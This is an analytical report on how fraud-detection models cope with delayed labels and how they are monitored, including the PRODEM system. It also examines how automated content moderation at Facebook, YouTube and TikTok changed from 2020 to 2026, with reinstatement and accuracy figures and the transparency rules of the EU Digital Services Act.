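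A classifier trained on 700 verdicts alone did better than one trained on 2.6 million older labels, and pooling the two sets gave a worse result than using the verdicts alone. The researchers give two reasons: the verdicts are more recent, and they concern the suspicious-looking payments among which the model has to choose its next 100 alerts. The verdicts have little influence in the pool because they contain only about 400 frauds, compared with nearly 4,900 in the older labels. The false alarms have even less influence. To balance the classes, each decision tree in the pooled classifier uses all the frauds but only an equally large random sample of genuine payments. On these figures, that sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the week's 300 or so false alarms, which are the best available examples of genuine payments that look like fraud.

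The advantage also held when payments changed abruptly, which the researchers simulated by joining payments from October 2013 directly to those from September 2014. The pooled classifier's precision fell from 76% in the month before the join to 39% in the month after, while the separate classifiers' precision fell from 79% to 59%.

In their 2018 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 75 million payments. In the newer data, from August 2014 to May 2015, separate classifiers raised alert precision from 61% to 77%. Counted by card, precision rose from 25% to 37%. These figures are lower because several alerts can concern the same stolen card. They are also closer to what investigators experience, since investigators make one call per card.

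Delayed labels were of little use by themselves. With a label delay of 15 days, a model retrained every day on delayed labels alone had a card precision of 24% in the newer data, compared with 23% for a model that was never retrained. A company could therefore update its fraud model daily and gain almost nothing if it used only delayed labels.

Hiring more investigators also helps. When the researchers raised the number of cards checked from 100 to 300 a day in the older data, the corrected precision of the separate classifiers rose from 40% to 48%. The number of defrauded cards found grew faster than precision, because the maximum that investigators could find also rises with the number of checks.

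### How the model's choices decide which labels arrive first

Investigators label the payments that the model flags, and those labels train the next day's model. A payment with a low score isn't labeled promptly, so a mistake about it can't be corrected quickly. If the payment is fraudulent and the cardholder never notices, the company eventually records it as genuine, and that label trains later models to give similar payments low scores.

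*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that late labels only make an estimate out of date, unless the model's decisions or the labels themselves affect which labels arrive. The estimate then becomes biased, which is a worse problem than delay alone. Automatic refusals cause the same problem. Mao and colleagues regard them as doubtful evidence of fraud because the company usually learns of a wrongful refusal only if the customer complains.

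The 2018 experiments show the bias fairly clearly. Training on the model's own alerts improves the list of alerts but worsens the ranking of the other payments, which nobody checks. In the newer data, the classifier trained only on feedback was good at picking the top alerts but had an AUC of 0.87 over all payments, against 0.94 for the separate classifiers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tested a hypothetical classifier that received the correct label of every payment immediately. It ranked payments as a whole best, with an AUC of 0.96, but its card precision was only 30%, compared with 37% for the separate classifiers.

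A standard remedy is to give more weight to training examples that had little chance of selection. When the researchers tried this on the feedback classifier, its alert precision fell from 73% to 68% on the newer data and from 73% to 59% on the older data. They had to use a different version of the algorithm, which may account for part of the drop. They think the remedy failed because a payment's chance of selection depends on how fraudulent it looks, so reweighting gives the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The remedy worked when they selected payments at random from those above €500.

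Another remedy, discussed in a later section, is to have investigators check some random payments as well, but they then catch less fraud in the short term. When Carcillo and colleagues tested this on 12 million payments with 100 checks a day, using five of the checks on random payments significantly lowered precision. Adding 1,000 random unchecked payments a day to the training data, and assuming that they were all genuine, improved precision by nearly 6%. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, only about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. But those two would be frauds that the model had missed, so this method improves the list without helping to find fraud outside it.

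### Predicting the model's failures before the labels arrive

If labels take months, a company can monitor the payments themselves for earlier signs that its model is failing, but a change in them is ambiguous. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, note that a popular sale item and a real fraud attack can both cause a shift before any labels are available. The sale leads to more false alarms, and the attack leads to more missed fraud.

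Researchers at Mastercard tried to predict the fraud model's errors directly. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents PRODEM, a system for labels that arrive one to six months late. It adds a second model, a neural network, to the fraud model already in use. The second model receives the same information about each payment and learns both to imitate the fraud model's score and to estimate the probability that the fraud model is wrong. It can be larger and slower than the fraud model because no customer is waiting for its output.

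PRODEM then counts the likely errors. If the fraud model flags a payment and the second model classifies the flag as a mistake, the payment counts as an estimated false positive. The system raises an alarm if the number of estimated false positives, or their ratio to estimated correct flags, exceeds 1.25 times its starting level. It also raises an alarm if the fraction of fraud, by value, that the fraud model catches falls below three quarters of its starting level.

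Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on nine months of data from each of two sources. One had more than 3 million card payments a month, with fraud in 0.42% of the approved ones. The other had about 5 million active accounts a month, 0.91% of them fraudulent. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the second model on the third month, then tested on the remaining six. They compared PRODEM with two statistical tests for changes in the data and two methods that treat the fraud model's uncertainty as a sign of error.

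| | Payments | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted errors that were real, PRODEM | 66% | 68% |
| Same, best alternative | 51% | 45% |
| Real errors that it predicted, PRODEM | 64% | 65% |
| Same, best alternative | 48% | 49% |
| Test month of first alarm, PRODEM | 4 | 4 |
| Same, best alternative | 5 | 5 |

PRODEM was clearly better than the alternatives at predicting individual errors and raised an alarm a month earlier, though it still missed about a third of the errors. It tracked false positives well. Over the six months they rose by 201% in the payment data, where PRODEM estimated 170%, and by 173% in the account data, where it estimated 144%. Its estimates of the value of fraud caught were much less accurate. That measure fell by 56% in the payment data, where PRODEM estimated 34%, and by 32% in the account data, where it estimated 51%.

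The test also gave PRODEM an advantage that a company might not have, because the second model learned from the third month's labels as if they had already arrived. If those labels took six months to arrive, the company could not finish training the model until the end of the ninth month, when the test was over. To get the alarm in the fourth test month, the company would need them within about three months. The results also include no false alarm rate, so it is hard to say how often PRODEM would warn a company of a problem that did not exist.

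### Whether PRODEM could recognise a new kind of fraud

The second model learns from past errors, so it may miss new kinds of error. Sethi and colleagues did not test this separately. This could be tested directly by removing every example of one type of fraud from the first three months and checking whether PRODEM detects that type when it appears later.

PRODEM's formulas suggest that its alarms could miss a new kind of fraud during the blind period. Suppose that the fraud model flags 1,000 payments a month, of which 600 are fraudulent, and misses another 400 frauds. If all payments have equal value, the model catches 60% of the fraud. Fraudsters then invent a scheme that adds 500 frauds a month, none of which the model flags. The flagged payments are the same as before, so the estimated false positives and their ratio to correct flags don't change, and two of PRODEM's three alarms don't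 go off. The fraction of fraud caught drops to 40%, which is low enough to set off the third alarm, but the published formula for that fraction divides by the true total value of fraud, which the company doesn't know during the blind period.

The company could estimate the total by adding up the frauds that the second model flags as missed by the fraud model. That would work only if the second model flagged the 500 new frauds. If they resemble payments that were genuine in the third month, it has no basis for flagging them.

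*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested simpler monitors on 590,540 online payments in a related experiment. The monitors tracked the payments' features and the fraud model's scores and confidence. They detected every simulated change in the features but missed pure concept drift, which leaves a fixed model's scores unchanged. The fraud model was very weak, but a better one would not have helped the monitors detect this drift. The drift would also have left the error estimates of PRODEM's second model unchanged.

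But new fraud usually leaves some trace. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) describes three unusual patterns that researchers found by exploring card data with heatmaps. The experts they worked with later confirmed two of them as fraud or highly suspicious. In one case, a card had made 66 payments, mostly of $0.99, to a single small merchant about three minutes apart. PRODEM might flag payments like these, but its published results give no reason to expect that it would. Payments that fraudsters manipulate customers into making could be even harder to detect, since the card, the device and the person are all genuine.

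Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a more general limit. Unless one assumes something about how fraud changes, all the payments up to today and all the labels that have arrived are compatible with every payment approved automatically today being genuine, and also with every one being fraudulent. No monitor can distinguish between these two cases before the new labels arrive.

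Deng therefore asks the company to state in advance how fast it thinks the risk could rise, and to automate only the decisions that its latest verified evidence, from randomly chosen checks, supports on that assumption. A simulation on online payments capped fraud at 2% of automatically approved payments. If the company assumed no change in risk, it could automate 84% of decisions. If it assumed the risk could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, it could automate only 5%, because the evidence was about two weeks old on average and the possible rise since then used up more than a third of the 2% limit.

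Even assuming no change, people had to review 24% of payments. A company with 160,000 payments a day would have to check more than 38,000 of them, but its investigators have time for only 100.

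## Facebook and YouTube when human reviewers were sent home in 2020

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent the people who review posts and videos home to protect them from COVID-19, while the software that looks for forbidden content kept running. Human review fell behind within days, whereas a fraud team with a fixed number of investigators falls behind gradually as payments grow. The companies responded to the loss of review capacity in different ways, and Facebook's figures in particular are harder to interpret than they look.

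### Who did what before March 2020

YouTube's software flagged videos that might break the rules, and people then decided what to do with them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers normally cleared millions of wrongly flagged videos every quarter. Reviewers spent time on these false alarms, but the videos stayed up. Their decisions also helped train the software.

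Facebook (2020) told reporters on a press call in May that its software screened each new post within hundreds of milliseconds. On another call in August, Facebook (2020) said that software supported reviewers by finding posts nobody had reported, ranking the posts waiting for review, and applying one reviewer's decision to many similar posts. Losing a reviewer could therefore prevent many more removals than that person would have made by hand.

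On March 16, YouTube announced that its software would temporarily remove some content without human review. Facebook first moved the review work to a smaller group of full-time employees, then arranged for most of its contractors to work from home.

### Under-enforcement or over-enforcement

YouTube described its decision as a choice between two kinds of error. It could have limited removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have taken down few innocent videos but left more forbidden ones up. The alternative was to let the software remove videos no person had checked, which would catch more forbidden videos but also take down more innocent ones.

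YouTube chose to remove too many videos rather than too few. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it considered missed violations especially harmful. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 921,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. To limit the damage to creators, YouTube did not issue strikes, its formal penalties, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

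These are the totals for all types of video, with the first-quarter removals and both reinstatement figures from Tubefilter (2020) and the appeals from TheWrap:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
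| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but on these figures they rose by a factor of 1.9. (TheWrap gives a lower first-quarter total, 5.6 million, which would make YouTube's statement correct.)

The rise in removals resulted as much from YouTube's choice to over-enforce as from the loss of staff. If YouTube had chosen to under-enforce, the same loss would probably have reduced removals. So the number of removals alone is a poor guide to whether a platform has lost its reviewers.

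### Appeals as a sign of error

Creators appealed about the same proportion of removals as before but won twice as often, which is good evidence that the software was making more mistakes than the old combination of software and people. The first quarter's success rate was not unusually low. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported 23,471 reinstatements from 108,779 appeals in the last quarter of 2019, or 22%. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube later revised the 2019 data because it had wrongly counted some videos as reinstated.

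The shares are slightly inexact because creators have 30 days to appeal. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that a reinstatement may result from an appeal or removal in an earlier quarter. This delay is unlikely to explain why the success rate doubled. At the old rate of 25%, the second quarter's appeals would have produced about 80,000 reinstatements. The other 80,000 would have had to come from earlier appeals, on top of the 41,000 reinstatements already counted in the first quarter. But creators filed only 166,000 appeals in the first quarter, and YouTube had assigned extra staff to keep the process quick.

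The number of wrong removals is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstatements give a rough minimum, 1.4% of removals. If the removals that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would have been about 5.6 million. That is probably far too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, and many removals carried no strike, so a creator might not have bothered to contest even an obvious mistake.

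Appeals also can't reveal the forbidden videos that stayed up. For those, YouTube has the *violative view rate*, the estimated percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that reviewers judge a sample of videos, so the estimate includes videos that the software missed. The rate, which excludes spam, is given in Google's *Transparency Report* as 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2019, 0.17–0.20% for the first quarter of 2020, 0.18–0.21% for the second and 0.15–0.17% for the third.

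Viewers therefore saw forbidden videos about as often as before, perhaps slightly more often, even though YouTube was removing nearly twice as many videos. Over-enforcement may have prevented a larger increase, but nobody can tell from these figures because YouTube did not try a less strict approach anywhere for comparison. YouTube began publishing the rate of such views only with its data for late 2020, so people outside the company could not check for missed harm while the experiment was under way.

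### Why Facebook's categories moved in opposite directions

Facebook reports how many pieces of content it "took action on", which means that it removed them, covered them with a warning or disabled the account. These are the figures in millions, mostly as the company first published them:

| Quarter | Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | Hate speech, Facebook |
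|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Q1 2020 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| Q2 2020 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Q3 2020 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 22.1 |
| Q4 2020 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Q1 2021 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 25.2 |
| Q2 2021 | 16.8 | 3.0 | 31.5 |

In the second quarter of 2020, the number of pieces of suicide and self-injury content that Facebook acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, while its action on hate speech more than doubled. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, attributed the fall mainly to Facebook's heavy reliance on people to review self-injury content. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) adds that reviewers also help improve the technology that finds identical and nearly identical copies. With fewer new decisions from reviewers, the software had fewer to apply to such copies.

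Working from home made this worse. Rosen told reporters that people can hardly review graphic images with their families around them. By August most reviewers were online again, but many could not review such images from home, so Facebook brought a small number back to its offices. Review capacity for one category of content can thus stay low even after most reviewers are working again.

Facebook had its remaining reviewers start with the most dangerous material, such as live videos and posts that suggested someone was about to take their own life, so the harm that got through may have grown less than the halved count suggests. Facebook published no figures to confirm this.

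Facebook, by contrast, acted on more hate speech because it was automating more of that work. It expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian in the first quarter, and in English, Spanish and Burmese in the second. In the first quarter, its systems found 89% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, and in the second they found 95%. Facebook calls this share the proactive rate. The systems found about 8.5 million pieces in the first quarter and 21.3 million in the second, while the number that users reported first barely changed, at a little over a million.

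The proactive rate measures who found a post, not who decided what to do about it, so it can't be read as the automated share. Likewise, software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed, but a person may still have decided to remove them.

### Facebook's missing appeals

Appeals require a second human review, so they draw on the same scarce reviewers. Facebook prioritized first reviews of severe reports over second reviews of other content. Users could still tell Facebook they disagreed with a decision, but it warned them that it probably wouldn't review the post again. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported that appeals had dropped to nearly zero in every category.

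Facebook's staff instead looked for patterns in the complaints and restored posts in bulk where they found a problem. In the second quarter, the company restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organized hate, all without an appeal. The terrorism figure equals about 6% of the 8.7 million pieces of content it acted on in that category, though some of the restored posts may date from earlier quarters. This method can find a faulty rule that removes thousands of similar posts, but it is much less likely to help someone whose post was removed by a one-off mistake.

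Facebook also stopped some of the sampling it uses to estimate *prevalence*, the percentage of views that go to forbidden content. It had no second-quarter figures for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity. Losing reviewers therefore weakened both Facebook's enforcement and two of the main ways to measure the decline. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, so its data could show that their success rate doubled. At Facebook, the same rise in mistakes could have gone unrecorded.

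The gap in the appeals data lasted two years. According to *Corrections and adjustments*, from Facebook's parent company, Meta, the published totals left out these expressions of disagreement until early 2022. From the second quarter of that year, Meta counted the ones it submitted for another review.

### How much the missing reviewers explain

The fall in self-injury enforcement on Facebook began too early for the loss of reviewers to explain all of it. The number of pieces of content Facebook acted on dropped from 5.0 million to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, but reviewers were sent home only in mid-March. Even if Facebook had acted on no self-injury content after that, the count would have fallen only to about 4.2 million. The 5.0 million was also unusually high, twice the previous quarter's 2.5 million. Because the count varied that much before reviewers were sent home, its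 later fall from 1.7 million to 911,000 is weak evidence by itself that losing them reduced enforcement.

Instagram provides better evidence. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (2020) credits improved text and image matching with a 40% increase in the self-injury content the company acted on there. Enforcement was rising until the reviewers left, then fell by 79%, from 1.3 million pieces of content to 275,000. Better detection should have raised the number, so the technology can't easily account for the drop.

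Mislabelling may explain some of the drop, however. Meta later found that Facebook and Instagram had acted on some self-injury content under the rules against violent and graphic content, and it moved those cases to the right category. It discovered part of the problem after regaining some manual review capacity in September 2020. Adding the two categories together removes the effect of this mislabelling. On Facebook the total fell by 41% in the second quarter, from 27.1 million to 16.0 million, so mislabelling between the categories can't explain that decline. On Instagram the total fell by only about 18%, so mislabelling could explain more of the drop there.

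The recovery when reviewers returned is stronger evidence than the fall. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) says that self-injury enforcement rose that quarter from 1.3 million to 2.5 million on Facebook and from 1.3 million to 3.4 million on Instagram, and attributes both increases to increased reviewer capacity. This is the company's own explanation, but it fits the timing of both the fall and the recovery.

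Hate speech enforcement did not go back down when reviewers returned, which supports Rosen's view that automation caused most of the rise. The absence of reviewers may still have contributed indirectly, because Facebook sped up a reorganization that let software act first on more content. When a reporter asked in August whether people stuck at home had simply posted more hate, Rosen again pointed to automation, but Facebook had not yet published an estimate of hate speech prevalence. Its first estimate covered the third quarter, too late to show what had changed in the spring.

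People stuck at home may also have uploaded more videos, which would have raised YouTube's removals. But at the same removal rate, uploads would have had to grow by 87% in one quarter to explain the whole increase. Extra uploads also wouldn't explain why creators started to win half their appeals.

### When the reviewers came back

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. Tubefilter (2020), citing a Financial Times interview, reported that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that machines could not be as precise as people. In one later quarter, creators won 13% of their appeals (46,372 of 369,398), well below the rate before the pandemic. YouTube's software and rules had also changed by then, so the return of reviewers may explain only part of the decline.

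Facebook recovered more slowly. In the third quarter of 2020, self-injury enforcement on Instagram was back up to 1.3 million pieces of content, and Rosen (2020) noted in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that some measures were returning to pre-pandemic levels. But most reviewers were still working from home. About 200 contract moderators had just signed a petition for better safety conditions as the company began calling workers back to its offices, according to Manila Bulletin's *Facebook reports progress on curbing hateful abusive content* (2020). On Facebook, self-injury enforcement did not pass its late-2019 level until the first quarter of 2021.

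Facebook also resumed publishing figures for prevalence, the share of views that go to forbidden posts. Rosen told reporters in February 2021 that prevalence matters because it captures "what we missed". Hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.07–0.08% in the fourth. But Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), a transcript of that call, attributes the drop mainly to changes in how News Feed ranked posts. Prevalence can therefore fall even if the company finds no more forbidden posts, because fewer people see them.

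Software faults complicated the recovery. In mid-November 2020, an error in Facebook's system for matching known images and videos made it miss content that sexually exploited children, which the company had to go back and remove later. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) attributes the 16.8 million pieces of self-injury content Facebook acted on that quarter to a technical fix that let the company go back and catch content it had missed. Much of that enforcement therefore made up for earlier misses, so Facebook's recall in at least some of the preceding months must have been lower than anyone could tell from the counts published at the time.

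## The growing automated share of content moderation, 2023 to 2026

In 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent their human reviewers home because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and later brought many of them back. Since 2023, platforms have been deliberately replacing human review with software. TikTok removed 91.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2023, 59% of them automatically, according to Business Recorder. By the second quarter of 2026, the automated share was 97.4%, which allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes as the highest yet.

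### TikTok's removals by quarter

These are TikTok's own global counts for nine of the fourteen quarters, in millions of videos. "Other removals" is the total minus the automated removals, and is presumably mostly videos that a person decided to remove.

| Quarter | Removed | Removed automatically | Automated share | Other removals | Reinstated (share of removals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 91.0 | 53.5 | 59% | 37.5 | 6.2 (6.8%) |
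| Q2 2023 | 106.5 | 66.4 | 62% | 40.0 | 6.8 (6.3%) |
| Q1 2024 | 167.0 | 129.3 | 77% | 37.7 | 6.0 (3.6%) |
| Q1 2025 | 211 | 184 | 87% | 27 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 190 | 164 | 87% | 26 | 7.4 (3.9%) |
| Q3 2025 | 204.5 | 186.6 | 91% | 17.9 | 9.0 (4.4%) |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 | 152.6 | 87% | 22.7 | 8.4 (4.8%) |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 | 178.0 | 97% | 6.0 | 8.8 (4.8%) |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 | 183.3 | 97% | 5.0 | 6.3 (3.3%) |

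Up to early 2024, automated removals seem to have added to human removals without replacing them. The counts in CBR's *TikTok releases its Q2 2023 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and Dawn's *TikTok takes action against 20.2m videos in Pakistan for breaching community guidelines* imply that automated removals more than doubled from their level in early 2023, while other removals stayed at around 38 to 40 million a quarter. The automated share therefore rose by almost 19 points.

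After that, people removed far fewer videos. The figures in Nairametrics' *TikTok removes over 3.6 million Nigerian videos in Q1 2025* (2025) imply about 27 million other removals in the first quarter of 2025, and those in The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh* imply about 26 million in the next quarter. IT-Online's counts imply only 6.0 million by early 2026. The automated share rose by another 20 points between early 2024 and mid-2026, this time mostly because other removals fell by 87%. Because the share climbed fairly steadily, it does not show when software began to replace people.

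The automated share of TikTok's removals had one clear dip, a four-point drop in the last quarter of 2025. Automated removals fell by 34 million from the third quarter (Lanka Business Online, *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*) to the fourth (Business Cafe, *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*), while other removals rose by nearly 5 million. Each change accounts for about half of the drop. The reason is unclear. TikTok had just refreshed its rules, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*, and software tuned to the old ones may have needed more human help for a while, but that is a guess. It is also unclear why other removals fell by almost 75% in the next quarter.

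Reinstatements give a rough check on accuracy. In April 2026, TikTok (2026) said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in late 2025. The ratio is lower than in 2023, when people made many more of the decisions, so the figures don't suggest that automation has made wrong removals much more common. But like YouTube's figures for 2020, they include only mistakes that someone contested and the company admitted. Reinstatements fell from 8.8 million to 6.3 million between the first and second quarters of 2026. Better software, fewer appeals or stricter review of appeals could explain the drop, and nobody outside TikTok can tell which without the number of appeals.

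### What the 97% leaves out

TikTok's users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, and TikTok removed about 0.45% of them. The automated share covers only those removals.

The human-reviewed share of all videos therefore can't be calculated from the automated share of removals. If reviewers had watched 10 million videos that quarter and removed 5 million, they would have checked 0.02% of uploads. If they had watched 100 million and removed the same 5 million, they would have checked 0.24%. The automated share of removals would be 97.4% in both cases, because it doesn't count videos that reviewers watched and left up.

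The 91.0 million removals in early 2023 were about 0.6% of uploads, which implies roughly 15 billion uploads. People removed about one in 400 of those uploads, compared with about one in 8,500 by mid-2026. Part of that decline occurred because uploads nearly tripled, which would have lowered the ratio even if reviewers had kept up their old pace.

A platform can also change the denominator by changing its penalties. TikTok (2023) said total removals dipped in late 2022 because it was keeping more low-harm videos out of its main feed, For You, instead of deleting them. The automated share of removals rose at the same time, which TikTok attributed to more precise software. The new penalty could also have contributed, through a mix effect. If software makes 60 of 100 removals, and the platform stops deleting 15 low-harm videos that people used to remove, the automated share rises from 60% to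 71% with no change in the software.

In mid-2026, TikTok removed 99.5% of the offending videos before any user reported them. Like Facebook's proactive rate, that figure doesn't show whether a person decided to remove each video.

### The European figures

TikTok also reports separately on the European Union, where it removed about 112 million pieces of content from July to December 2025, 93.8% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The global figure for the same months, calculated by adding up the two quarters, is 89%, but it covers only videos. The European figure also covers live streams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Global Dating Insights, so the difference doesn't show that TikTok automates more in Europe.

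The wider scope also makes it hard to compare the European reports with one another. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals under the company's Community Guidelines for the first half of 2025. The total for the next six months is four times as high, but it includes comments and removals under TikTok's advertising and shop policies. The accuracy figure also changed, from 99.2% of all moderation to 97.6% of automated decisions "confirmed as correct". The implied error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%, though this may only reflect the different measure. At 97.6% accuracy, about 2.5 million of the 105 million automated removals would have been wrong.

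TikTok's automated share in Europe was 94.1% of 104 million removals in the first half of 2026. It had risen by only 0.3 points, while the global share for videos rose by about eight points over the same period. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 64 more moderators for the EU than six months earlier, so its European staffing showed no obvious drop to match the sudden worldwide fall in other removals at the start of 2026.

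### The arguments for and against

TikTok removes about two million videos a day. It reported in 2025 that it took down more than 90% of violating content before anyone had viewed it, which would be very hard to do if each video had to wait for a reviewer. The company has been piloting large language models to make moderation faster and more accurate. Automation also reduces how much violence and abuse people have to watch, though probably by less than might be expected from the number of removals. The videos that software can't settle may be among the more disturbing ones, and a smaller staff has to watch them all.

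Moderators have the most direct objection, because they can lose their jobs. TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By its August 2026 report, it had 3,738, 41% fewer. Meanwhile, its EU audience had grown from 136 million in October 2023 to 189 million, so the number of moderators per million users fell from about 46 to 20.

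Fewer moderators can also mean less knowledge of particular languages. Kroet found that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish even before most of the cuts. By then it had also reduced the number for English, French and German and added staff who were not assigned to any language. If nobody on the staff reads Maltese, the company will struggle to find out how often its software misjudges Maltese posts.

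The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed under the Digital Services Act, or about 50 million. People made many of those decisions, so 30% isn't an error rate for software. But with so many reversals, platforms can't treat appeals as a formality, especially if no person looked at the case before the appeal.

### What European law requires

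The EU's Digital Services Act, introduced in October 2022, requires platforms to disclose their use of automation and to keep people involved in appeals. It does not limit how many moderation decisions they may automate.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish regular transparency reports that describe any automated moderation, its purpose, its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts someone's post must give that person a *statement of reasons*, which has to mention any use of automated means. The platform also sends the statement to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023, as *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) explains.

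Article 20 requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. TikTok may therefore let software remove a video by itself, but it may not let software alone reject the appeal. However, the article doesn't plainly require a person to examine every appeal, and a platform might argue that an employee who oversees a system deciding thousands of appeals an hour provides enough supervision.

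This rule could make appeals the main work of reviewers at a heavily automated platform. In each of the first two quarters of 2026, TikTok reinstated more videos worldwide than it removed without automation. If TikTok also reversed 30% of appeals, its 6.3 million reinstatements in the second quarter would imply about 21 million appeals, four times the number of videos removed without automation.

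In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

### Error rates from different tests

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common EU template for their transparency reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format, from eight large platforms, for the second half of 2025. The platforms had to state the accuracy of their automated moderation (the fraction of all cases it judged correctly), its precision (the fraction of flagged cases that really broke the rules) and its recall. Some of the results look very odd:

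| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |

Because violations are rare, Facebook's software can miss nearly half of them and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. With a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%, the software finds 520 of them, misses 480, and wrongly flags about 22 other posts. Those 502 or so mistakes give it an accuracy of 99.95%, compared with 99.9% for a program that never flags anything.

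TikTok's numbers must come from a very different test. With its precision and recall, accuracy can be as low as 91.8% only if about 96% of the cases tested broke the rules, whereas TikTok removes less than 1% of uploads. The recall of 93.8% is also identical to the share of violating content that TikTok says its systems handled without human review, so TikTok may have calculated recall by dividing automated removals by all removals. If so, a forbidden video that neither software nor people noticed would not count as a miss, and the figure would measure very little of the harm that gets through.

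Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of cases, which suggests that they are averages or come from separate tests. YouTube's recall of 0.15% also seems too low, given how many of its removals have begun with automated detection. It may count only violations that software handled from start to finish. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no figures by language or country. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, but an average for Belgium can't show whether software works as well in Dutch as in French.

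### The Transparency Database

The public database appears detailed enough to show how much each platform automates. The eight platforms sent it 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025. Each one records whether the platform detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partially or not at all automated.

Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms fill in these fields in incompatible ways. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. X marked almost all of its statements as manual but reported dealing with nearly every post on the day it appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions as partially automated but claimed very high levels of full automation in its transparency report. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their transparency reports but marked no decisions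 in the database as fully automated.

Vague categories are part of the problem. Suppose a reviewer bans an image and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. One company might call those removals fully automated because no person looked at the copies, while another might call them partially automated because a person made the original judgement. Both descriptions are defensible, but the first company would report a far higher share of fully automated removals. The researchers want regulators to define the terms more precisely.

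The platforms also include different sets of decisions in their transparency reports and in the database. X reported 20.9 million actions under its own rules but sent none of them to the database, where it files only cases of illegal content. TikTok reported 259 million such actions in its transparency report and 169 million in the database. YouTube's two counts of its actions on advertisements differ by less than 2%, but the share it describes as automated is far higher in the report than in the database.

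The database is also not much use for spotting a sudden change, because statements can arrive weeks after the decisions they describe. The median delay was 31 days for X and nearly 18 days for TikTok.

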